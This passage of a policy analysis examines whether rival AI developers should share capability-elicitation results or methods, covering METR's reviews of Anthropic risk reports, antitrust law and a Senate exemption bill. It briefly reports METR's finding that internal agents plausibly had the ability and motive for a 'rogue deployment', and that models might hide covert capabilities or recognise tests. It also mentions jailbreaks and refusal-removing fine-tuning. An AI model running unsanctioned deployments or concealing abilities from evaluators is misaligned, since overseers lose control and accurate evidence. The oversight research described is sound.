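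The hacking result looks like the weaker of the two. The researchers found that most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Several of these failures resemble METR's spurious failures, and a better scaffold might have fixed some. The researchers cited work in which scaffolds that track progress and delegate subtasks had improved hacking performance. Outsiders can raise this objection only because the paper describes the failures, and they can test it because the weights are public. With a closed model, they would need the developer's help to raise or test it.

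The comparisons with other open-weight models have a different flaw. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so the scores understate what an attacker could get from them. The flaw makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not undermine the decision to release it. The researchers did use jailbreaks when models refused to answer, and Forum members exchange techniques of this kind.

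The paper also shows why "we elicited the model thoroughly" is a poor substitute for an outline of what testers did. OpenAI published such an outline for gpt-oss without releasing code or data, though it was writing about a model it intended to give away. Developers can more easily be open about reassuring results than alarming ones, and the record doesn't show how OpenAI would have reported a model that crossed the threshold.

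### What outside reviewers can judge

On the public record, companies have shared their most sensitive information about capabilities with evaluators but not with each other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to private information such as how staff used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

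Each company could read that conclusion, which covered its competitors' unreleased models as well as its own, without having to send a rival any transcripts or scaffolds. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The pilot is probably the best precedent for sharing findings about unreleased models, but it covered only one kind of risk and does not show whether companies would let METR publish precise scores.

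METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a better test of what gets lost when a company withholds material. Anthropic removes parts of these reports before publishing them but shows reviewers more of the text. For a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that the public did not see. METR also relied on its own earlier measurements of how long a task Claude models could complete, so it did not depend entirely on Anthropic's evidence.

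In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about models automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and later issued an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. A reviewer with private access can therefore criticize a report as well as approve it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". That claim depends on how well the models' capabilities were elicited. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic acknowledged that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

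METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

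Some of the examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission did not change the overall verdict, and it concerned how Anthropic monitors its models, not how it elicits their abilities. But if METR had not reported it, rivals and other readers of the public version would have been too reassured about the monitoring.

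Reading the internal report had limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the conclusion mostly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so their agreement depended on good elicitation. Reviewers working from a document can spot a gap in the argument or a test Anthropic forgot to run, but they would have to run the model to find out whether a better scaffold would have brought out an ability that Anthropic missed. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

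Anthropic gave METR much more to work with in November, supplying a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR might have reached this sharper disagreement with less access, since the two reviews covered different sections of the report.

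The terms of publication also changed. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, although it made no cuts and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In November, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed information.

The November terms would work well for sharing elicitation findings. METR could tell rivals that a reported limit on a model's capabilities looked sound, and that its opinion depended significantly on a method it could not describe. But METR needs the companies' permission for any inside access, which gives it some reason to avoid a public dispute with them.

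### The cooperation reported in September 2026

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to airlines helping each other with safety. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. The Bloomberg story contains nothing about what the companies had told each other about their models.

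As part of this work, the companies planned a standards body and were considering modelling it on the regulator that oversees American brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) gave its name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

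A standards body could make companies' published findings easier to compare by setting rules for how they test their models and report the results. It would not need to pass any findings between its members. If it also inspected the tests, its staff would need to see the private scaffolds, and members would want assurance that no inspector was about to return to a competitor. A body modeled closely on the brokers' regulator would face this problem, because that regulator examines firms as well as writing rules for them.

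Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Less than a week later, a lawsuit accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies facing such a claim have a reason to keep any exchange narrow, and their lawyers may prefer that they disclose little about it.

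## How competition law treats the two kinds of information

Lawyers who vet exchanges between rival developers would probably classify information differently from the proposal. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, exists to stop rivals from coordinating when they should be competing. A capability score for an unreleased model can help rivals coordinate more than a general technique can, so the results that the proposal treats as safe to share may carry the greater legal risk.

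### The Sherman Act and sensitive information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn some agreements outright, whatever their purpose. These "per se" violations include fixing prices, dividing up customers and, usually, restricting output.

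A plaintiff must show that the companies had an agreement, written or unwritten. A company that slows its research on its own initiative does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

Exchanges of information are a harder case because they can weaken competition even when the firms promise each other nothing. If two bakers tell each other every Friday what they will charge on Monday, neither has much reason to cut prices. Lawyers use the term "competitively sensitive information" for facts about a firm's prices, costs, output or plans that could help rivals coordinate. Courts usually judge an exchange with no such promise under the rule of reason, considering how recent and specific the information is and whether customers can see it too.

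The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, and state attorneys general can also sue, but businesses and individuals bring most cases. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. A company therefore has to consider the risk of these other suits as well as what the federal agencies would tolerate.

### Why a finding can be riskier to share than a method

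*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) surveys how US antitrust law might apply to cooperation between AI developers. One risk is exchanging information that includes projected release dates or pricing plans. A footnote adds that a competitor with access to a non-public model might infer market-sensitive information from it. Felstead does not develop this point, but a model's evaluation score can support some of the same inferences.

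Suppose company B has a new model ready. All the numbers here are invented. Releasing it now would earn B 75. Waiting three months to improve it would earn 100 if its rival, company A, has nothing better on the way, but only 40 if A launches a stronger model in the meantime. If *p* is the chance that A has a stronger model, waiting is worth

100(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 100 − 60*p*

B releases now if waiting is worth less than 75, meaning *p* is above about 0.42. At *p* = 0.5, waiting is worth 70, so B releases. Then A tells B that A's next model, after thorough elicitation, scored well below B's on a hacking test. B lowers *p* to 0.1, which raises the value of waiting to 94, and customers get B's new model three months later. The companies made no agreement and never mentioned a release date.

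A high score from A would have made B hurry, so sharing findings does not always weaken competition. But companies more readily share reassuring results, which let a rival slow down. People worried about AI risk might welcome B's three-month delay, particularly if B spent the time on safety testing, but an antitrust court would start by treating the delay as a harm to customers.

The antitrust risk depends on which finding is shared. A score for a model already on sale reveals little that rivals could not measure themselves. News that an unreleased model passed a biology threshold reveals less about its commercial prospects than a score on hacking or programming, which are closer to what customers pay for. Reports of how much effort went into elicitation seemed fairly safe when the concern was leaking techniques, but they look riskier under antitrust law because they disclose labor and computing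 costs.

A general method for keeping an agent's notes in order reveals much less about what its inventor plans to sell, when, or at what price. Sharing it also tends to make the recipient a stronger competitor, which is good for customers. The inventor may have excellent commercial reasons to refuse, and Section 1 does not oblige it to help a rival. Its product managers would object to sharing different documents than its antitrust lawyers would.

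Sharing techniques can raise antitrust problems too. Developers who must hand over every new technique have less to gain from inventing one, and a few leading companies might pool their techniques and agree to shut newcomers out. The proposed line also carries a risk. Each company may decide by itself to keep its techniques secret, but if rivals promise one another that none of them will publish or license any, a court could examine that agreement.

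The inversion is a difference of degree. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and developing models jointly are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such work under the rule of reason. A neutral evaluator can reduce the risk further by telling each company only what it needs to know. US agencies once described how hospitals and doctors could safely exchange price and cost data in a similar way. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five providers. The agencies have since withdrawn that guidance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It would have suited frontier AI badly anyway, because METR's pilot covered only four companies and a three-month-old warning may concern a model that is already on sale.

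The legal risk also depends on what the companies promise to do about a finding. Felstead examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett (2023) in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, notify one another when a model fails, and then all pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The notice is an elicitation finding, and it is the same in all four versions of the scheme.

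If each developer decides freely whether to pause, Felstead sees little antitrust concern. If developers sign a contract with each other to pause, a court might treat it as a per se illegal limit on output. If each has a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop, the arrangement may still act as a coordinated limit on output, though independent and objective tests would strengthen the case for judging it under the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, complying does not violate antitrust law. Companies that exchange findings without promising any response therefore face less antitrust risk, but the safety benefit then depends on each recipient's judgement.

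### Joint research in American and European law

American law already favours joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and broadened in 1993, requires courts to judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the antitrust agencies, a plaintiff can recover only actual losses rather than the usual triple damages. Partners who win in court may also recover their legal fees.

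The act's definition of a joint venture includes "the development or testing of basic engineering techniques", which describes elicitation methods well. It also includes collecting, exchanging and analysing "research or production information", which would cover many findings. Sharing information about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution does not qualify unless the venture reasonably needs it. A scaffold is well inside these limits. A ceiling for an unreleased model is research information too, but rivals could infer something from it about what its developer is about to market. The partners could argue that they need the score for their research, but they would find it much harder to argue that they need the release date.

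Felstead thinks the act probably covers joint work on test protocols and the exchange of technical benchmarks. But the guarantee protects people "making or performing a contract". According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which supports a new exemption, researchers working on urgent risks often cannot wait for formal contracts, so the act's notification procedure will generally be unavailable to them. An agreement signed in advance might solve part of this problem if it were broad enough to cover unforeseen warnings.

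European Union law also favors joint research, but on different conditions. Regulation 2023/1066 exempts many research agreements from the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. Felstead quotes its reasoning that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Competitors generally qualify for the exemption only if their combined market share is at most 25%, which two leading AI developers might exceed, depending on how regulators defined the market.

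The regulation also requires that all partners have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use. This complicates the proposed line, because two companies that developed an elicitation method together could not rely on the exemption while one of them withheld the method from the other. Each could still withhold what it had developed alone, except for some existing know-how that the other could not do without.

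The EU is stricter about information on future products. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors list future product characteristics that matter to consumers among the types of information whose exchange can be illegal by its very nature. A capability score for a model due out next month could count as such information.

A case about diesel cars comes closest to reversing the proposed line, because the European Commission accepted joint work on a tool but penalised rivals for sharing information about how well their cars would perform. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans exhaust gases. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. At technical meetings, the carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for a cleaning fluid and exchanged sensitive information about them, which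 removed uncertainty about how far each would exceed the legal standard. The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation raised no concern, including jointly developing software to control the dose of the fluid.

### A bill that sorts information by purpose

On 23 July 2026, US senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill with House colleagues that would settle much of this for AI. The press release from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which foreign developers train their own models on the outputs of American ones. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed it. The text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, is much broader and covers both elicitation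 findings and elicitation methods.

The exemption applies to information about six kinds of danger. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran might steal, distil or weaponise a model in a way that threatens national security. A model might substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon. It might disrupt critical infrastructure. It might weaken people's ability to monitor it or shut it down. It might improve AI systems by itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes. It might be vulnerable to unauthorised access. Most dangerous-capability findings would fit this list, but a score on an ordinary programming test would fit only if the companies could connect it to one of these dangers.

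The bill allows companies to exchange information to protect against, identify, evaluate, test, analyse, prevent, investigate or mitigate a covered risk. Elicitation for a safety test clearly counts as evaluation. The exchange must have this as its "exclusive purpose", but the bill's definition of that phrase allows "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action to serve other ends. It gives no percentage, so the courts would have to decide how much commercial motive is too much.

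Companies may give each other assistance as well as information, including software, hardware, data and personnel. One company could therefore send another its scaffold, its fine-tuning data or the engineers who built them. The clause that allows this does not distinguish results from techniques. A scaffold would be protected if both companies used it only to test for dangerous hacking ability, but the 60% score it produced would not be protected if one company shared it to help the other set prices.

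A company that receives information or assistance keeps the exemption only if it uses the material for a covered purpose and has "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. The bill lets the company choose the controls. For example, the company might store a rival's code separately, log who opens it, and keep people who have read it away from product work for a time.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. It would need records from the time of the exchange, such as a note of why the safety team asked for the scaffold. The bill would not stop anyone from suing over conduct outside the exemption, and even a company that had done nothing wrong might have to pay for part of a lawsuit before it could establish its defence.

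The bill's protection for sharing does not cover price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. Unlike the research act, the bill does not list marketing plans among these exclusions, so a capability finding that hints at a coming product would not automatically lose protection. A company's report of how much it had spent on elicitation might fall under the exclusion for cost information.

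Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model, but only after giving the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. Sharing information would require no notice. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an exchange by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. An exchange might do so if it spread a scaffold that made many models better at breaking into computer systems.

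### When a shared scaffold ends up in a product

Suppose company A gives company B the scaffold from the earlier invented example, which adds 13 points to the score of B's model on a hacking test. In March, B's safety team runs the scaffold, finds that the model is more dangerous than they had thought, and strengthens the safeguards. The Senate bill would probably protect both companies if they could prove their purpose. In June, B's product engineers copy the part of the scaffold that condenses long notes and put it in a coding assistant that B sells.

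B has used A's assistance for something other than a covered purpose, so it cannot claim the exemption for that use. It is less clear whether B also loses the exemption for receiving the scaffold in March. The bill makes the recipient's exemption depend on how it uses the material but leaves open whether later misuse affects protection for the earlier receipt, so a court would have to decide.

Losing the exemption does not mean B has broken the law. The bill sets no penalty for commercial use itself, and a plaintiff would still have to show that A and B made an agreement that unreasonably restrained trade. Customers have probably gained from B's better assistant. The plaintiff would have a stronger case if A and B had been swapping product techniques for months while refusing to deal with a smaller competitor.

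The exemption protects A from antitrust claims as long as A acted in good faith and for a covered purpose. That would be harder to prove if A had expected B to use the scaffold in products, or had received a product technique in return. To get compensation for the copying, A would have to rely on its contract with B or on trade-secret law, so the exemption would do little about the commercial loss that makes developers reluctant to share methods.

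Other uses are harder to classify. B might run A's scaffold against the coding assistant before release to test whether criminals could misuse the assistant. The tests would improve the product, but their purpose would be to reduce a covered risk. If B built the scaffold into a service that finds security holes for paying customers, it would be reducing cyber risk, but earning money might also be more than an insubstantial part of its purpose. An engineer who had read A's code and later joined the product team might reinvent the note-keeping trick without meaning to copy it. The bill requires only reasonable controls that limit other uses, so B would not necessarily lose its exemption over one such leak.

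Strict controls can also weaken safety testing. A company that separates its safety testers from its post-training teams so that it can accept a rival's scaffold may elicit its own models' capabilities less well.

Controls work better for elicitation techniques than for results. A company can restrict access to code and check who has opened it, but it cannot stop an executive who has learned a rival's capability ceiling from remembering it when the company sets a release date. Antitrust lawyers worry most about that use of the information, and it might leave no record.

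### The position in December 2026

In the United States, companies have less official guidance than they had three years ago, because in December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that the safety zones would have helped leading AI developers, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse collaborations outside them.

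In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. The FTC's questions included whether information and data sharing would benefit from additional guidance. The agencies later extended the deadline for replies to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). In its reply, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still working on the update in July, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported, and they do not appear to have published a draft since.

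Congress has not passed the Schiff and Banks bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The protections in the 2015 cybersecurity law on which the Schiff and Banks bill is modelled will lapse on 11 December unless Congress renews them. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

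The administration has been cool towards the companies. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In his September essay calling for restraint, Dario Amodei also asked for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slowdown. Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). Ferguson thought regulation would protect established companies from challengers, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'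 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same objection from the administration.

These officials were mostly reacting to a request to slow AI development together, which is far more likely to break the law than exchanging test results. The lawsuit *Buist v. Anthropic* also concerns the companies' alleged slowdown. Four consumers filed it in a federal court in California on 18 September, seeking triple damages and an injunction. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to companies asking the government for AI rules.

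The case does not concern elicitation findings, but it could affect how companies exchange them. Rivals who had secretly agreed to slow down would want to check that everyone was complying, and regular reports of each other's capability ceilings would help them do so. A plaintiff could therefore present an innocent safety exchange as a cartel's monitoring system. The plaintiffs also treat the companies' talk of needing a waiver as evidence that they knew their conduct was legally risky, which may discourage executives from raising such questions in public.

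### Whether companies need an exemption

Members of the Law Reform Institute, which helped to shape the bill, make the fullest case for legislation in a Just Security article. They argue that researchers sometimes have to warn a competitor before attackers find the same weakness, while company lawyers need time to analyse each exchange. An advisory opinion from the FTC or a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan, often takes months. General guidance would come faster but would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

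The article draws on cybersecurity, where the two agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing information about cyber threats. Enough uncertainty remained that Congress passed the 2015 law. The article concedes that the law may not have moved the legal boundary much, but says it made the boundary far clearer. As evidence that uncertainty still matters, it quotes the Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, who testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation. The companies compete fiercely, so they may sometimes blame the law for silence they would have chosen anyway. But a purely commercial explanation is less likely for distillation, because they share a strong interest in stopping it.

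Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis, Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

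Another panel member raised a more important legal objection. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it said, cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that judges applying the rule of reason must consider how an agreement affects competition, and cannot accept a general defence that competition itself is unsafe. On that reading, rivals who agreed to delay a model could not justify it simply by showing that the delay had made the public safer.

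The objection applies much more strongly to agreements to slow down than to exchanges of elicitation results or methods. Companies that exchange test results can argue that they avoid duplicated work and sell more reliable products, benefits that courts recognise under the rule of reason. Felstead considers it unclear whether genuine safety cooperation would violate current law, but still sees considerable merit in an exemption because the uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreaks without an exemption, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's released models. The hardest case is the regular exchange of ceilings for unreleased models, where the safety value and the antitrust risk are both highest.

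For that exchange, the agencies' slowness may matter less than Just Security suggests. Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a standing procedure once, before an urgent case arose, such as one in which an independent evaluator receives every result and passes on only the news that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Several members of the Chamber's panel recommended business review letters for this kind of purpose, though one had doubts about how well today's agencies would perform. Consumers like those in *Buist* could still sue after a favorable review.

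## Other places to draw the line, tested on hard cases

Developers could divide information by who receives it. For example, an independent evaluator could see everything and tell rivals only when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Separating findings from methods would then matter less, because no competitor would receive a method. Developers could also divide information by its purpose, its age, how widely a technique helps, or whether other people would have tried the technique anyway.

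### Giving methods to an evaluator in confidence

Under the recipient rule, a developer gives its methods in confidence to an outside evaluator or a government institute, and rivals receive only findings. Developers already do part of this. UK AISI reports in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tooling and details of their safeguards.

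Much of what UK AISI publishes is general. Its 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments came with a checklist anyone can use, covering how to choose a baseline, run a pilot study and fix egregious failures. Within the institute, researchers report failed experiments as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat them. Rivals who exchanged only scores would lose that benefit. In June 2026 UK AISI released parts of the software behind its evaluations, a month after agreeing to share research findings and best practices with Australia's institute.

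The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies can join the tests. When CAISI and the British institute found security problems at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, the companies themselves published the resulting improvements, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The centre, since renamed CAISSI by the government, also publishes general methods. In November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the government's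 abbreviation for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra help a model gives its user.

METR guards facts about models more closely than techniques. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. The strictest covers what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it and which company made it. Only the researchers involved know these things, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely inside the organisation and eventually publishes much of that work. This is close to the reverse of the proposed line. The comparison is a little unfair, since METR has no product to protect and can give away its own methods, but METR does treat leaking a result about an unreleased model as very damaging, as an antitrust lawyer might.

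Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains why the company uses evaluators as intermediaries. Some of its safety information could help attackers, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore began giving a METR team access like an employee's, and METR publishes evidence and conclusions.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much an intermediary may have to leave out. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is a good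 model for reporting a capability ceiling. However, rivals received only METR's interpretation of the removed evidence, even though much of that evidence was ambiguous and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, objects to relying on this kind of judgement. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors to verify anything cleanly, because companies don't make standardised claims and nobody has settled how to measure the danger. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't improve the methods. The objection is weaker for a hacking test with a fixed scoring rule, since an evaluator can at least rerun the test, but it applies fully to the judgement that nobody could have elicited more from the model.

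An evaluator that held the methods of companies A and B could try A's scaffold on B's model, but METR's precautions would make this difficult. For each evaluation, METR makes a copy of its agent and analysis code that only the people on that evaluation can open, so an improvement learned from A would not automatically reach the team testing B. METR could relax this rule only with A's consent, and B would then learn something about how good A's scaffold is. A government institute might also be unable to act on a bad result. The trade association techUK (2024) explains that the British institute is not a regulator and that developers decide whether to release their models.

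A body that stores several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Its staff must also watch for subtler leaks, such as meeting titles visible on a room display, or denying that they have access to one model in a way that reveals they have access to another.

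Governments can also change who may receive a model. The Trump administration asked developers not to give the British institute new models before release, then reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Private auditors may take on more of the work. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

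### Purpose, generality, novelty and delay

Under the purpose rule, developers may share anything, including code, if the recipient uses it only to find or reduce danger. The Schiff and Banks bill contains the most detailed version. The rule suits safety teams because nobody has to decide whether a transcript counts as a finding or a method. It is hard to enforce because one team can use a file for safety work while another uses the same file commercially. Company A could hide a harmless quirk in its scaffold, such as an odd variable name, and look for it in Company B's products, but this would detect only copied code, not copied ideas.

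The generality rule would let developers share a fix that helps one model or one dangerous domain, and withhold one that helps everywhere. It addresses the commercial worry that rivals will turn safety techniques into better products, though no one has worked out such a rule in detail. To apply it, a company has to measure how general a technique is. Testing one scaffold on three models in four domains, with and without the scaffold, takes 24 sets of runs. The answer may still be unclear, because transfer varied widely in the published experiments. The company that owns the technique would also run the tests, and it has an interest in finding that all its valuable techniques are general.

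The idea of drawing the line at novelty has a clearer origin. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that the main question is whether people would have done something anyway. The commenter's example was ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent that somebody set up in 2023 with the goal of destroying humanity. The commenter thought that trying a careful imitation before a model's release was plainly good if people were going to build ChaosGPT soon, but that building a better version that users would not have tried, or building one much sooner, was probably a bad idea.

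The commenter saw two difficulties. Some cases will be unclear because nobody knows in advance exactly what other people will try. Large developers might also all build something only because each expects the others to. The commenter thought this second problem mattered little for ChaosGPT, which somebody would have built regardless. It matters more for a secret technique known to two companies, since either might release it in the belief that the other was about to.

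In another online discussion, a researcher who was testing whether language models can do science drew a more practical boundary. The researcher wanted to measure the models without making them better scientists or publishing ways to do so. Working for a long time on improving a scaffold seemed to cross that boundary, while "bog-standard few-shotting or fine-tuning" did not (few-shotting means putting a few worked examples in the prompt). This version of the novelty rule is easier to apply, because a company can count the weeks its engineers worked. Effort is an imperfect guide, though, since one team can take months to reach an idea that a competitor has in an afternoon.

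Someone replied that the researcher was worrying about the wrong thing, because publishing a hard test, or a good result on it, speeds up the field far more than publishing a simple scaffold. They gave the example of Sakana AI's automated research system, saying its scaffold mattered less than the news that a model could carry out a research project from start to finish, at least roughly. Whether hard tests have this effect depends on whether the large developers already have equally good ones, which the commenter did not know. The researcher conceded that the reply might be right, but was sceptical of any argument general enough to forbid testing what models can do. If the reply is right, the novelty rule should cover findings too, because a surprising score can be newer to rivals than the technique behind it.

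The delay rule would have developers share methods after a fixed time. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw immediately and publish it later, commonly after 90 days. That gives the people who can fix the flaw early notice, whereas the delay rule would make rivals' safety teams wait.

How much they lose depends on how fast techniques spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 10% chance each month of finding a technique by itself. The chance that it still lacks the technique after *t* months is

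0.9^*t*

which is 53% after six months and 28% after a year. The owner gives up less by sharing late because the rival has probably found the technique already, but the rival's safety team gains less for the same reason. A delay works best when a technique loses its commercial value before it loses its value for testing. That is plausible, since safety teams have sometimes omitted even standard steps. It works badly if the delay is longer than the gap between rival models, because B will then have released its model before the technique that would have tested it arrives.

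The rule is easy to apply because it requires little judgement and no classification of techniques. Its weak point is the start date, because only the inventor knows when it first had a working technique. The inventor can also restart the clock by calling a small improvement a new technique.

### Six cases

The table applies the proposed line and the five alternatives to six cases. "Evaluator" means the material goes to the evaluator and rivals learn only the result. "For testing" means rivals may have the material but may use it only for safety work.

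| Case | Proposed line | Recipient | Purpose | Generality | Novelty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a tool-formatting bug | Withhold | Evaluator | For testing | Withhold if many models need it | Share | Share later |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | Withhold | Evaluator | For testing | Unclear | Share the outline | Share later |
| General agent scaffold | Withhold | Evaluator | For testing | Withhold | Share the standard parts | Share later |
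| Training environments built for an evaluation | Unclear | Evaluator | For testing | Share if the domain is dangerous | Unclear | Share once replaced |
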